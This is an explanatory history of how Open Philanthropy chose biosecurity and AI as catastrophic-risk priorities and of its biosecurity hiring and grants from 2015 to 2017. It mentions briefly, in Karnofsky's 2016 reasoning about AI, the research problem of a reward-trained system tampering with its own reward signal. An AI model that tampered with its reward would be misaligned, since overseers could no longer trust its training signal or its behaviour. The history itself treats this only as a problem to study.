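# Open Philanthropy's biosecurity program and its place beside AI risk, 2015 to 2017

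## How biosecurity and AI were chosen from a list of catastrophic risks, 2013 to early 2015

Open Philanthropy is an American grantmaker funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. It grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator known for recommending charities that help very poor people. It began as GiveWell's partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation that Tuna and Moskovitz started, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). On November 18, 2025, it was renamed Coefficient Giving. By then it had directed more than $4 billion in grants, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy.

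Two of Open Philanthropy's programs, artificial intelligence and biosecurity, concern global disasters. It uses "biosecurity" to cover natural pandemics, laboratory accidents, bioterrorism, biological weapons and "dual use" research, meaning legitimate research whose results or materials could also do great harm. Staff chose the two areas from a longer list between 2013 and early 2015. Almost everything known about how they chose comes from their own blog posts, research pages and interview notes. It helps that these include a good deal of doubt and disagreement, but they are not an independent account.

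### The list and the criteria

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of GiveWell, drew up an early version of the list in *Possible global catastrophic risks* in May 2013. Its seven entries were things that might reverse, halt or badly slow the worldwide rise in living standards. The first entry grouped biological weapons and AI with nuclear weapons, as technologies that could make wars, terrorism and accidents more dangerous. The second was natural pandemics. The rest included climate change, asteroids and an oppressive government taking over much of the world.

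Karnofsky thought it quite unlikely that any of these would kill everyone in the next hundred years or so. A superpower would have little reason to use a weapon that could destroy the human race, and rogue groups had a poor record of obtaining the most powerful weapons. A natural disease would need a historically unusual mix of deadliness and contagiousness. Even then, some people would survive in remote places or government refuges.

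Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014) defines a global catastrophic risk (GCR) as one bad enough to change humanity's very long-term course for the worse. The outcomes range from a dramatic slowdown in the growth of living standards to the end of industrial civilization or extinction. A high death toll alone is not enough to meet this definition. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, whom GiveWell interviewed, noted that some other definitions cover events like the Second World War, which did enormous damage without much altering humanity's development over the very long run.

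In *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* (June 2014), GiveWell research analyst Alexander Berger assessed global catastrophic risks by three criteria: importance (how much is at stake), crowdedness (how much others already do) and tractability (how far money can help). Such risks are important almost by definition, but he estimated that natural catastrophes cause perhaps hundreds or thousands of expected deaths a year, which is few compared with ordinary global health problems. The case for importance therefore depends on new technologies, which could make a catastrophe much more likely, and on how much weight one gives to future generations.

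The risks did well on crowdedness because few institutions have a reason to deal with them. Most of the benefit of preventing a catastrophe goes to people not yet born, who cannot hold a government to account. The rest is spread so widely among the living that no group lobbies for it. Berger's impression was that American philanthropists spent hundreds of millions of dollars a year on climate change and tens of millions on nuclear security. He knew of no other global catastrophic risk that drew more than single-digit millions.

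Tractability was the weak point, because humanity has little practice with such events and may have to get its response right the first time. A funder would also struggle to tell whether its grants had reduced the risk. Berger tentatively thought the two strong scores outweighed the weak one. But other funders may avoid a problem because nothing useful can be done about it. When a reader, Chris Corliss, raised a similar concern in the comments on the GiveWell blog, Berger conceded that a lack of other funders only suggests overlooked opportunities and that there might turn out to be none.

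### Why a disaster short of extinction would matter

In GiveWell's *The moral value of the far future* (2014), Karnofsky accepted that most of the good GiveWell did might come through its effects on later generations, and said this made him more interested in catastrophic risks. He did not go as far as some people who care about the distant future, who conclude that only extinction really counts. *Astronomical Waste*, an essay by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had argued that so many people might one day live that protecting their existence outweighs everything else. Karnofsky could find no obvious flaw in Bostrom's reasoning, but he would not let his decisions be dominated by an argument that relied on specific, largely speculative predictions about the remote future.

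Nick Beckstead, who worked on catastrophic risks at Open Philanthropy, made a different argument in August 2015, some months after staff had set their priorities. In GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015), he granted for the sake of argument that the long-term future matters overwhelmingly, but argued that lesser catastrophes still deserve about as much attention as extinction. He called a chain of events that kills hundreds of millions of people a "level 1" event and one that kills everybody a "level 2" event. Level 1 events seemed to him far more likely than level 2 events for every risk he knew of, except possibly AI. If civilization might not fully recover from a level 1 event, such events could together endanger the long-term future as much as extinction does.

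Suppose, for illustration, that a pandemic that kills hundreds of millions is a hundred times as likely as one that kills everyone. If civilization had a 1% chance of never properly recovering from the smaller pandemic, the two would threaten the long-term future equally.

The argument depends on that chance of failed recovery, which Beckstead had no way to measure. He pointed out that the scientific and social progress of the last few centuries has no parallel, that historians disagree about what caused it, and that almost no event of the relevant size has happened since it began. He compared humanity to someone tending a sapling without knowing how saplings work, who could hardly be confident that it would still become a great redwood after losing 40% of its branches. He also wrote that a catastrophe might do the most damage in the few places that are strong in innovative science, or shift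 power to authoritarian states, and that a weakened world would then face the next dangerous technology with worse institutions.

Colin Rust, one of the readers who objected, observed that historians usually credit the Black Death with raising wages and loosening serfdom for the survivors in Western Europe. Beckstead answered that the plague struck before rapid progress had started, so it is weak evidence of what a similar shock would do now. That seems right, but it removes evidence on both sides and leaves an argument from ignorance. Beckstead openly called the probability highly uncertain and thought full recovery more likely than not.

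Carl Shulman of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, agreed with the thrust of the post but distinguished the total risk from the value of extra work. He argued that if institutions give no special priority to extinction scenarios, work on those scenarios may be more neglected, even when lesser disasters make up as much of the total risk. Beckstead went through the risks and found that for most of them, extinction scenarios and lesser disasters were about equally neglected. Shulman largely accepted this reply.

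On Beckstead's view, preparing for a very bad flu is also work on the long-term future. A funder who cared only about extinction would have little reason to fund most pandemic preparedness. Beckstead thought AI was the one area where extinction might be about as likely as a lesser catastrophe.

### Four interviews about biosecurity

GiveWell first looked at biosecurity in a "shallow investigation", a brief study that staff use to decide whether a cause deserves more of their time. They called this one "rather cursory". It consisted mainly of interviews between July and October 2013 with four people: Paula Olsiewski of the Sloan Foundation, Michael Osterholm of the University of Minnesota, Jennifer Olsen of the Skoll Global Threats Fund, and Tom Inglesby, head of the Center for Health Security (CHS), a biosecurity think tank then at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center.

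GiveWell's *Biosecurity* (2014) describes a field that received a great deal of money from government and very little from foundations. Researchers at CHS had estimated US federal spending on civilian biodefense at about $5.6 billion in 2012. Less than 10% of that went to programs devoted solely to biodefense, and the rest paid for programs that also served other purposes, such as scientific research or general disaster preparedness. Skoll was the only foundation GiveWell could find with a dedicated biosecurity program, and it had spent about $1.5 million on the area in 2011.

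The Sloan Foundation had been the main private funder of biosecurity, with about $44 million between 2000 and 2010. Sloan funds most of its areas in ten-year cycles, according to GiveWell's *A conversation with Paula Olsiewski on July 19, 2013* (2013), so its departure probably wasn't a judgment about the cause. Olsiewski, a Sloan officer, gave the program partial credit for government guidance on tracking sales of potentially dangerous DNA and for drawing the FBI into synthetic biology. If her assessment of her own foundation's work is right, Sloan changed what the government did while spending less than a thousandth of the federal budget each year.

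In GiveWell's *Conversation with Tom Inglesby on October 2, 2013* (2013), Inglesby suggested that money for biosecurity was scarce because funders interested in security had long seen biological threats as a public health matter, while funders interested in public health saw them as a security matter. Interest rose after the anthrax letters of 2001, then fell as years passed without another prominent attack. By his account, the budgets of the federal agencies working on biosecurity had fallen by about half in five years, and researchers were losing the means to do independent work.

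GiveWell found no systematic estimates of which biological threat was worst. It guessed that natural pandemics were the largest current danger and that engineered pathogens could overtake them in the medium or long term. The first part of that guess matches Osterholm's view in GiveWell's *A conversation with Michael Osterholm on July 30, 2013 about pandemics* (2013). He thought the agents terrorists were most likely to use would do less damage to public health than a flu pandemic. Anthrax does not spread from person to person, and the United States had a stockpile of smallpox vaccine, but a new flu strain could spread worldwide before anyone had made and distributed a vaccine. Inglesby put more stress on engineered pathogens. Researchers had already made flu viruses transmissible between animals that resemble humans in this respect, and he feared both a laboratory escape and malicious use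 of the published methods. Staff later came to see deliberate attacks as the greater worry.

GiveWell interviewed only four people, and they knew one another's work. Sloan had funded both Inglesby's center and a report on flu vaccines by Osterholm's center, and the spending estimate came from Inglesby's staff. All four had reason to welcome a new donor. GiveWell had one outside check on their complaints, a 2011 report in which the Bipartisan WMD Terrorism Research Center gave American preparedness for a global biological crisis an "F" on five of seven criteria.

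### The ranking of June 2014

By the summer of 2014 GiveWell had published shallow investigations of seven risks. In comparing them, Berger first set aside most natural hazards. The US National Research Council had estimated in a 2010 report that the chance of an asteroid impact big enough to possibly cause a global catastrophe was 1 in 700,000 per year, and NASA was already tracking 93% of the asteroids of that size. Volcanic eruptions that could cause major crop failures were a larger concern, with a chance of under 1% per century, but nobody could prevent one.

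He added a general argument from the age of the human species. If humanity faced a 10% chance of extinction from natural causes every 10,000 years, the chance of surviving thirty such periods, or 300,000 years, would be 0.9^30, about 4%. Humans have lasted roughly that long, so either they were very lucky or the natural risk is lower.

The calculation is crude because a risk of 1% per 10,000 years would still give a 74% chance of surviving to the present, so survival is only weak evidence against a risk of that size. The record still gives a rough ceiling of 10% per 10,000 years, or about 0.1% per century. Berger guessed loosely that each of the three risks he ranked highest might carry a 1% or greater chance of extreme harm within 50 to 100 years. By "extreme harm" he meant damage likely to change civilization's long-term course, which is a wider category than extinction, and a species can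 survive many disasters that would have wrecked an industrial society.

Berger warned that "anthropic bias" can make this kind of reasoning suspect, because any species able to look back on its past must have survived it, however dangerous it was. He defended the reasoning by saying that his checks of individual hazards supported the same conclusion. Corliss also objected that a long record of survival should be just as reassuring about the risk that humans destroy themselves. Berger replied that there is no comparable record for that risk, because nuclear weapons and other technologies that could cause global destruction are far newer than the species.

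Berger ranked biosecurity first. A biosecurity program could address both credible present threats and more speculative future ones, and a philanthropist might be able to influence a much larger amount of government money. Research on geoengineering and its governance came second. Solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, might offer a fast and cheap response if climate change turned out far worse than expected. It might also be cheap enough for one small country to start alone, which could lead to conflict. AI came third. Nuclear weapons could do comparable harm, but Berger thought that field was more crowded.

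### The disagreement about AI

Berger was not confident that AI belonged even in third place. He thought most academic AI researchers did not see the rapid development of powerful autonomous agents as a substantial risk. They worried more about accidents in crucial systems and AI-enabled crime, neither of which he counted as a GCR. He was inclined to defer to them, but he stayed interested because he had seen no rigorous public assessment by credible AI researchers that supported their lack of concern. He thought such an assessment would be worth funding even if it proved them right.

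Karnofsky disagreed in a note included in the post. He granted that expert opinion was a reason to doubt whether there was much useful preparation to do yet, but he thought the stakes justified the work even if it had a fairly low probability of making a difference. He wanted full-time, properly funded efforts with substantial input from mainstream computer scientists, and he believed that none existed. He guessed that experts were inactive because nobody had looked hard enough, rather than because they had good grounds for confidence.

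In the comments on the GiveWell blog, Beckstead cited a Future of Humanity Institute survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers, 29 of whom had answered. Their median estimates were a 5% chance that AI would go from human level to superintelligence within two years and a 10% chance that superintelligence would have an extremely bad outcome. Beckstead multiplied the two and got 0.5%, which he called substantial. The product of medians from separate questions isn't strictly anyone's actual opinion, and he offered the figure only as a rough one. Berger put more trust in a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which had played down radical outcomes, than in a survey with a 29% response rate. He also suspected that people are reluctant to give odds as long as 1,000 to 1, even on things they think very unlikely.

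They disagreed less than it sounds. Berger agreed that a sizable fraction of the field might put the risk between 0.1% and 0.5%, and that such figures would warrant concern if true. Both also considered it better established that researchers thought little could be done about the problem.

### Biosecurity becomes the first hire

Staff's "stretch goal" for 2014 was to commit to a few causes, each with someone working on it for several years and a budget of $5 million to $30 million a year. By early 2015 they had replaced this with a longer list of priorities and a plan to make at least one "big bet", either a full-time hire or a grant of $5 million or more. GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project update* ranked a biosecurity hire first.

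Some of the reasons were the ones Berger had given. Governments spent heavily on preparedness but still left gaps, so a modest private program might redirect public money. Staff also liked measures that help against both ordinary outbreaks and future engineered ones, because work with visible short-term benefits is easier to sustain. But they worried that a program sustained by short-term results could lose sight of its long-term purpose. Weighing short-term benefits against long-term ones called for a specialist's judgment, as did choosing among the many possible grantees, from local agencies to intergovernmental bodies and companies. The Ebola outbreak in West Africa might bring new money into the field, but staff doubted that this money would pay for most of the promising work.

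Staff had meanwhile come to rate AI higher, partly because of a conference that the nonprofit Future of Life Institute held in January 2015. They now called biosecurity the most threatening risk on the list "with the possible exception of artificial intelligence". But AI had too few researchers and organizations to fund to keep a full-time grantmaker busy. Berger had counted the scarcity of other donors in its favor the year before, but Elon Musk had just committed $10 million to the same kind of work. Staff decided to keep in close touch with the Institute and see what gaps Musk's money left.

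## Hiring a program officer and making the first grants, 2015 and 2016

Open Philanthropy ranked a biosecurity hire first in March 2015, but the person it chose did not start until the middle of 2016. In the meantime, one officer came to work full-time on AI, and two senior staff spent much of their time on it. The AI work took up time that staff could have spent on the biosecurity search.

### The job and the people already there

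The new biosecurity program officer would have $10 million to $15 million a year to give away at first, and more if good opportunities kept turning up. The Sloan Foundation, once the field's main private funder, had averaged a little over $4 million a year. The job in Open Philanthropy's posting, *Program Officer, Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness*, ranged from disease surveillance, new drugs and vaccines to laboratory safety and the governance of dual use research, anywhere in the world. Staff said their engagement with the field had been limited, and they left the strategy to the new officer. They were particularly interested in risky work with a large potential benefit, including early-stage research and long-term support for advocacy groups.

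The ideal candidate would have at least ten years' experience, five of them in a leadership role, and good contacts among policymakers, civil servants and researchers. Staff conceded that few people, if any, would meet every criterion, and they set no strict minimum. They also wanted someone comfortable thinking in terms of expected value (weighing each outcome by its probability) and challenging a manager. The new officer would report to Elie Hassenfeld, managing director at GiveWell, and would be employed by GiveWell until Open Philanthropy became a separate organization.

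Howie Lempel, Open Philanthropy's program officer for global catastrophic risks in general, handled biosecurity until a dedicated program officer arrived. His colleague Nick Beckstead had been investigating catastrophic risks for Open Philanthropy as a contractor while at the Future of Humanity Institute, and joined full-time in December 2014. Both were generalists, and they soon had to work on AI as well.

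### A first grant without a specialist

Lempel led the work on the first biosecurity grant, $300,000 in April 2015 to the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense. Former senator Joe Lieberman and former secretary of homeland security Tom Ridge headed the panel, a bipartisan group of former politicians and officials. It held four meetings in Washington where experts described the state of American biodefense, and it planned to publish recommendations that autumn.

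Open Philanthropy thought the panel had a reasonable chance of improving federal policy. The panel's staff had told it that some politicians wanted to act but lacked people to design policies and draft bills. Open Philanthropy also hoped to learn from the panel how a varied group of experts ranked the many possible ways of improving preparedness, because nobody on its own staff knew enough to rank them. Lempel went to three of the panel's meetings, which brought together many of the people a new funder would need to know.

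By early February 2015 the panel had raised about $125,000, all from the biodefense industry, toward a budget of roughly $570,000, and it had postponed its third meeting for lack of funds. This is fairly good evidence that the work would not have gone ahead at full scale without the grant, but it isn't evidence about whether the work would improve policy. About a third of the budget went to honoraria of $8,000 to $10,000 per person per event.

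Open Philanthropy had its own doubts about the grant. The WMD Terrorism Research Center's 2011 report card, a similar effort, seemed to have changed little. The panel was concerned with defending the United States, including against non-contagious weapons such as anthrax, whereas Open Philanthropy cared most about pathogens that could cause a worldwide catastrophe. After Open Philanthropy had decided to make the grant, the panel's director, Robert Kadlec, left for a job with a Senate committee. The panel had appealed to Open Philanthropy partly because people had recommended Kadlec.

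For the rest of the year, hiring came before grantmaking. In December 2015 Open Philanthropy published its staff's suggestions for where individual donors could give, and Lempel suggested CHS, which he considered the most influential think tank in the field. He added that staff had not taken the time to look at its track record in detail or at how it would use more money.

### How AI moved ahead

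In January 2015 Lempel and Jacob Steinhardt attended the Future of Life Institute's conference on AI in Puerto Rico for Open Philanthropy. Elon Musk gave the Institute $10 million, and it invited researchers to apply for about $6 million of that. This was the first formal competition for grants in AI safety research, and Open Philanthropy wanted the academics who took part to find it worth their time. Lempel read the first-round applications with the help of Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and later chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. They found more good proposals than $6 million would cover, and around May Open Philanthropy's staff told the Institute to expect at least another $1 million.

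Staff then talked to applicants and AI researchers, passed suggestions to the Institute, and attended the late June meeting where a review panel made the final choices. Staff settled on $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal the panel considered among the strongest. The competition funded 37 projects out of nearly 300 applications.

Part of the problem was that the terms of Musk's gift required the Institute to spend it evenly over three years, at $2 million a year, so any project lasting only one or two years would have left some of the money unused. Open Philanthropy's contribution got around this, and staff also persuaded many applicants to spread their work over a longer period. Staff had some complaints about the Institute, which had led them to expect more very strong proposals than they found. Fortune (2015) reported on the grants at the start of July, and Good Ventures' *Future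 of Life Institute* gives August 2015 as the date of the award.

In its progress update that September, GiveWell called the results "suboptimal in hindsight". Staff thought that if they had spent less time investigating the grant, they could still have recommended it and made more progress in the search for a biosecurity specialist. The grant was less than a quarter of the $5 million threshold they had set for a "big bet".

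It is hard to tell how much delay this caused. In the same six months, staff working on US policy had found two program officers, Chloe Cockburn for criminal justice reform and Lewis Bollard for farm animal welfare, so the organization could hire quickly when it concentrated on hiring. But the biosecurity search went on for at least half a year after the Institute received its grant, so the grant can explain only part of the delay. Staff may also have had trouble finding someone who knew both public health and security.

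Staff had also changed their minds about whether AI needed a specialist. In March Open Philanthropy had described the field as "relatively thin". By September interest was growing and new projects were appearing fast enough that staff thought a full-time officer was worth considering. A contractor, Daniel Dewey, had started a closer study of the field. He had worked at both the Future of Humanity Institute and the Future of Life Institute and had helped with the grant competition. His contract work served as a trial, which went well enough that Open Philanthropy hired him. He was on the staff by the end of April 2016, when the biosecurity officer had accepted an offer but not yet started.

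### The plan for 2016

In *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, published on April 29, 2016, Karnofsky (2016) made AI a major priority for the year. Dewey would work on it full-time, with significant time from Karnofsky and Beckstead and help from other staff, while biosecurity would have its one new program officer.

Karnofsky hoped to recommend at least $10 million in biosecurity grants over the next year, the same figure he set for criminal justice reform and for farm animal welfare. He set no figure for AI and said there might not be many grants, because the main aim was to lay the groundwork for later ones.

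Karnofsky explained the reasoning at more length the same year in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He saw at least a 10% chance of "transformative" AI within 20 years, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Such AI could cause a global catastrophe if someone misused it, or by accident if a very capable system pursued a goal that its designers had specified badly. Few people were working to prevent this, and he knew of no other private funder on Musk's scale. His main doubt had long been whether anyone could do useful work so early, but conversations about open technical problems had persuaded him that they could. One such problem was how to prevent a system trained with rewards from tampering with its own reward signal.

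Karnofsky admitted that AI had few grants ready to make, which would normally have counted against it because Open Philanthropy was shorter of staff than of money. In March 2015 the lack of ready grants had been a reason not to hire an AI specialist. Now he thought the stakes were high enough to justify the considerable time somebody would have to spend finding researchers and working out what to fund. Biosecurity already had think tanks, training programs and university researchers that could use a grant at once. One officer could plausibly spend $10 million there in a year, which helps explain why biosecurity got less senior attention than AI despite its larger budget target.

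He also worried that he was in an "echo chamber", hearing mostly from close advisers and from effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. To check, staff asked 35 AI researchers to talk with them, making a particular effort to reach skeptics. Twenty-five had agreed by the time he wrote. Staff met fewer strong skeptics than they expected, but a few prominent researchers they thought likely to be very skeptical had declined, so the sample probably leaned toward agreement.

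Karnofsky expected the plan to have "major opportunity costs", mainly in choosing new causes and in improving how staff estimated cost-effectiveness and wrote up their grants. A year later, he wrote in *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* that no one had needed to cut or suspend other top-priority work because of AI. Staff had spent less time than planned on those general improvements, though separating from GiveWell had also taken more work than they expected. Nothing in his account suggests that biosecurity lost out again after it had its own program officer.

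### Jaime Yassif and the grants of 2016

The new officer was Jaime Yassif. According to Open Philanthropy's *New Team Members*, she had been a science and technology policy adviser at the Defense Department, where she focused on oversight of the Cooperative Threat Reduction Program, which helps other countries secure or destroy weapons of mass destruction. During that time she also worked at the Department of Health and Human Services on the Global Health Security Agenda, an international effort to help countries prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. She therefore had experience in both security and public health, fields that, by Tom Inglesby's account, had each left biosecurity to the other. She was probably less senior than the ideal candidate described in the job posting, since she had been a fellow in an early-career program in 2012.

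In May 2016, before she started, the International Genetically Engineered Machine (iGEM) Foundation received $520,000 over three years for safety and security work, according to Good Ventures' *iGEM*. iGEM runs an international synthetic biology competition for student teams. Lempel had been in regular contact with its safety advisers for about a year. Of the grant, $450,000 would pay for a full-time staff member to screen the teams' projects before students began handling potentially dangerous material, and $70,000 was for a workshop.

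Open Philanthropy saw uses for this grant beyond the competition. Student projects are a rough guide to what synthetic biology has made possible, and a government could try out a proposed rule at iGEM before applying it more widely. Open Philanthropy also saw a risk that the competition would leave the new employee no time for such experiments. Claire Zabel, another of the generalists, investigated the grant's 2018 renewal for a further $420,000. In 2016 she worked mainly on one-off grants for other catastrophic risks, particularly climate change and nuclear weapons.

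Yassif's first large grant, in August 2016, was a renewal for the Blue Ribbon Study Panel. Open Philanthropy gave the panel $1.3 million to spend as it judged best through the end of 2017, and had added $500,000 by February 2017. The panel had published 33 recommendations and would now choose three to five to press for. Open Philanthropy thought its earlier grant to the panel had probably already affected policy. A House defense bill and a separate Senate bill contained language calling for two things the panel had proposed, a White House council to coordinate biodefense and a national biodefense strategy. The director of the CIA had also cited the panel's work in a speech.

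The evidence is suggestive, but neither bill had become law. Yassif had read the report, spoken to the panel's staff three times by phone, and judged its influence from materials they supplied. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that Congress might have considered similar measures anyway.

In October, Open Philanthropy granted $2,744,000 over three years for the Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Initiative, a CHS program that introduces about 28 fellows a year to the different parts of the field and connects them with one another and with senior experts. The grant works out to about $33,000 per fellow, although some of the money was for alumni. The Defense Department had funded the program's first five years but was not planning to renew its support that year, for reasons Open Philanthropy understood to be unrelated to the program's quality.

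In *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security*, Open Philanthropy's reasoning starts with staff's belief that the small number of biosecurity experts would limit how fast the field could grow, however much money a funder offered. Staff also thought that specialists in different branches of biosecurity had too little contact, and that some of the fellows would go on to run biosecurity programs in government. They thought highly of the program partly because of the opinion of Yassif, who had been a fellow there in 2012, a connection Open Philanthropy disclosed. She knew the program firsthand but was not a neutral judge of it, and the only other grounds Open Philanthropy gave were the program's reputation and its own good opinion of CHS.

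Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation received $643,415 the same month, according to the date in Good Ventures' *Center for International Security and Cooperation*. The grant was for two years of research by Megan Palmer, with a third year possible if the work went well. Palmer studied how to govern biological science and technology. According to Open Philanthropy's *Center for International Security and Cooperation* (2016), one of her plans was to use past and future iGEM competitions to study how young scientists come to take safety seriously and whether the habit lasts.

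A smaller grant of £88,922 (about $116,000) helped the Future of Humanity Institute hire Piers Millett to work on biosecurity. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017) describes it as part of a larger grant to the Institute, which was made later for logistical reasons. The field had so few specialists that a new funder was bound to keep meeting the same people. By 2018, for example, Millett was also leading iGEM's safety work.

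### Whether biosecurity met its goal

In his review of the year, Karnofsky counted "a bit over $21 million" in biosecurity grants, more than twice the goal. He included every grant that he and Cari Tuna had approved, even if the paperwork was unfinished. One grant to CHS made up $16 million of the total, and Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017) gives its award date as January 2017. Without that grant, biosecurity would have reached little more than half its goal, since the grants to iGEM, the Study Panel, the fellowship program and Stanford come to about $5.2 million, or $5.7 million with the Study Panel's extra half million. But Karnofsky had set the goal in late April 2016 for "the next year", so a grant made in January 2017 still counts toward it.

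Open Philanthropy had no target for AI grants but gave about $11 million, roughly half of it to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley.

In February 2017, Inside Philanthropy's *Bill Gates Sees a Threat That Could Kill 30 Million People* described Dustin Moskovitz and Tuna as top new funders in biosecurity. Karnofsky did not think he could yet point to any tangible impact from the biosecurity work, most of which dated from the second half of the year. His assessment was more guarded than the one Open Philanthropy had given of the Study Panel a few months earlier.

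He also explained that staff had started with grantees that they already knew and that could use money immediately, and had set priorities more systematically only afterward. The three priorities were assessing the risks, managing the dangers of biotechnology as it became more powerful and easier to obtain, and building up independent policy research and advocacy. Palmer's research fits the second priority and the Study Panel fits the third, but none of the smaller grants of 2016 was mainly for assessing risk.

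## The Johns Hopkins grant and the other grants of 2017

The $16 million that CHS received in January 2017 was about three times what Open Philanthropy had given to all of biosecurity in 2016. The grant was to last three years, and CHS could spend most of it as it judged best. CHS had just moved from the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center to Johns Hopkins University. Open Philanthropy hoped the grant would help fill two gaps. Almost nobody had recently worked on biological risks that could cause a global catastrophe, and few people did any biosecurity policy research or advocacy independently of government.

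### The case for CHS

CHS relied heavily on government grants and contracts. Its senior staff spent much of their time winning and managing them, and Open Philanthropy thought this limited which projects CHS could choose and how candid its advice could be.

Open Philanthropy thought highly of CHS's research, though staff had not reviewed all of it. The works they valued most included Atlantic Storm, a 2005 exercise in which former senior officials played heads of state during a smallpox attack, and a 2015 survey that found considerable disagreement among experts about the likelihood of a bioterrorist attack.

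The evidence that CHS had influenced policy was weaker. Open Philanthropy had the impression that CHS's record was strong in the late 1990s and early 2000s but less clear since. It attributed this to tight funding, dependence on government money and officials' declining interest in biosecurity. A grant could help with the first two, but officials might remain uninterested.

The decision depended heavily on Yassif's opinion, as it had for the fellowship grant a few months earlier. She spoke with CHS's leaders, read material they gave her and asked other experts about the center's work. CHS staff also reviewed Open Philanthropy's public explanation of the grant before publication.

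Open Philanthropy thought the main risk was that CHS gave global catastrophes a lower priority than Open Philanthropy did and might choose different projects. It was "not particularly concerned", because it planned to discuss priorities with CHS throughout the grant. In Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Open Philanthropy Project Awards $16 Million to Center for Health Security* (2017), Yassif called the two organizations' goals "well aligned" and did not mention this difference. Open Philanthropy also warned that some work on catastrophic risks might be controversial and that any large expansion can go wrong.

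### Where the money would go

Open Philanthropy had no detailed budget, but it expected CHS to use the money roughly as follows.

| Use | Amount per year | Effect on CHS's budget |
|---|---|---|
| Freeing staff from less important projects | $1.5 million | Replaces other income |
| Making up for money UPMC had provided | $1.3 million | Replaces other income |
| New staff | $1–1.3 million | Adds to the budget |
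| Direct costs of projects | $1.2–1.5 million | Adds to the budget |

These uses add up to between $5.0 million and $5.6 million a year, but Open Philanthropy expected CHS's annual budget to rise by only about $2.7 million, from $5.3 million to $8 million. The last column is an inference that accounts for the difference. If staff stopped taking on lesser projects, CHS would lose the income from them, so about half the grant would replace other money. That half would mainly let staff choose their projects rather than do more work. The whole grant would also leave CHS relying on one donor for about two thirds of its budget.

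CHS planned to devote one third of its total funding and staff time to global catastrophic risks. On a budget of $8 million, that is about $2.7 million a year, the same as the expected increase over its $5.3 million budget before the grant. CHS could therefore take on the new work without shrinking its general program.

Open Philanthropy accepted the two thirds for general preparedness because many of the systems used in an ordinary outbreak, such as disease surveillance, the distribution of drugs and vaccines, and emergency medical teams, can also stop it from growing into a pandemic. This argument is more convincing for an outbreak that starts small than for a deliberate release in many places at once, when there may be no early stage to contain.

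### The other policy grants

Georgetown University's Center for Global Health Science and Security was in a similar position on a smaller scale, with four experts and most of its money coming from US government contracts and grants for particular projects. In March, Open Philanthropy awarded it $3.5 million over three years. According to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown Center for Global Health Science and Security* (2017), the grant would free slightly more than half of the core staff's time for policy research. They planned to study the international response to biological attacks and the best ways to build laboratories that detect outbreaks. They would also audit the Global Health Security Agenda, which was organizing hundreds of millions of dollars in aid. Open Philanthropy knew of no independent analysis of how governments used that aid.

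In October Open Philanthropy gave the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) $6 million over three years. NTI is a Washington nonprofit that former senator Sam Nunn and the philanthropist Ted Turner founded in 2001 to reduce the danger from weapons of mass destruction. Its biosecurity program planned to work in China and to work on international norms for dual use research and new ways of detecting outbreaks. Open Philanthropy was particularly confident in the program's new head, Elizabeth Cameron, who had led work on biodefense and international health security at the White House's National Security Council. It expected NTI to engage only moderately with global catastrophes, and it mainly doubted whether NTI could carry out such an ambitious plan on time.

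The smaller grants of the year were closer to Open Philanthropy's particular worries about biotechnology and extreme risks:

- In May the National Academies received $452,545 for an international meeting on how to govern dual use research. In Open Philanthropy's *National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine*, staff argued that many countries were expanding their biotechnology without adequate safeguards.
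- The BioBricks Foundation received $152,950 for biosecurity activities at SB7.0, a synthetic biology meeting in Singapore that June. The money paid for a panel discussion and for a fellowship, organized with CHS, that brought together 30 early-career scientists and policymakers from 20 countries, according to Longterm Wiki's *BioBricks Foundation*.
- In November David Manheim received $65,308 to research existential risk from infectious disease, as Open Philanthropy's *David Manheim* records.

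### Vaccines and antivirals

Open Philanthropy also asked its own scientists where research money might reduce the danger from a new virus. Chris Somerville and Heather Youngs, the biochemists who ran its science grants, had no prior expertise in the question and each spent about seven weeks on it. They and a scientific adviser wrote about 150 pages of rough notes, which Open Philanthropy did not publish. Claire Zabel drafted the public version, *Research and Development to Decrease Biosecurity Risks from Viral Pathogens*, which Open Philanthropy published in April 2018.

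Somerville and Youngs found vaccine research crowded. They saw no substantial obstacle to developing a vaccine against some types of pathogen in under 100 days, not counting tests of safety and effectiveness, though they knew of nobody who had done it. RNA vaccines, which give the body's cells instructions for making part of a virus, had done well in animals, but no regulator had approved one for humans. Less than three years later, RNA vaccines were among the first in wide use against COVID-19.

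Antivirals that work against many viruses looked more neglected. A vaccine usually protects better, but researchers have to develop it after a new virus appears. A government could stockpile a broad antiviral in advance. Most existing antivirals treat only one or a few diseases, and viruses evolve resistance to them. The scientists were most interested in "host-directed" drugs, which act on proteins in the patient's own cells that viruses need in order to multiply. Many viruses depend on the same proteins, and resistance seemed less likely to develop. But healthy cells use these proteins too, so side effects can be severe, although cancer patients had tolerated some of the drugs for limited periods. Open Philanthropy said it planned to fund work on broad antivirals.

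Open Philanthropy left some risks and some promising countermeasures out of the report because discussing them publicly might do more harm than good. Harm from spreading true information is called an "information hazard". The omissions were probably sensible, but they make it harder for outsiders to check how it chose its priorities.

In November 2017, before the report appeared, Open Philanthropy gave the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design $11,367,500 over five years, mostly to develop a universal flu vaccine. It counted the grant under both science and biosecurity. David Baker and Neil King planned to design tiny protein particles displaying parts of the flu virus that vary little between strains, so that the immune system would learn to recognize every strain. Antibodies against these parts had protected mice against every flu virus tested, but Open Philanthropy acknowledged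 that researchers did not yet know how to make a vaccine that would reliably produce them in people.

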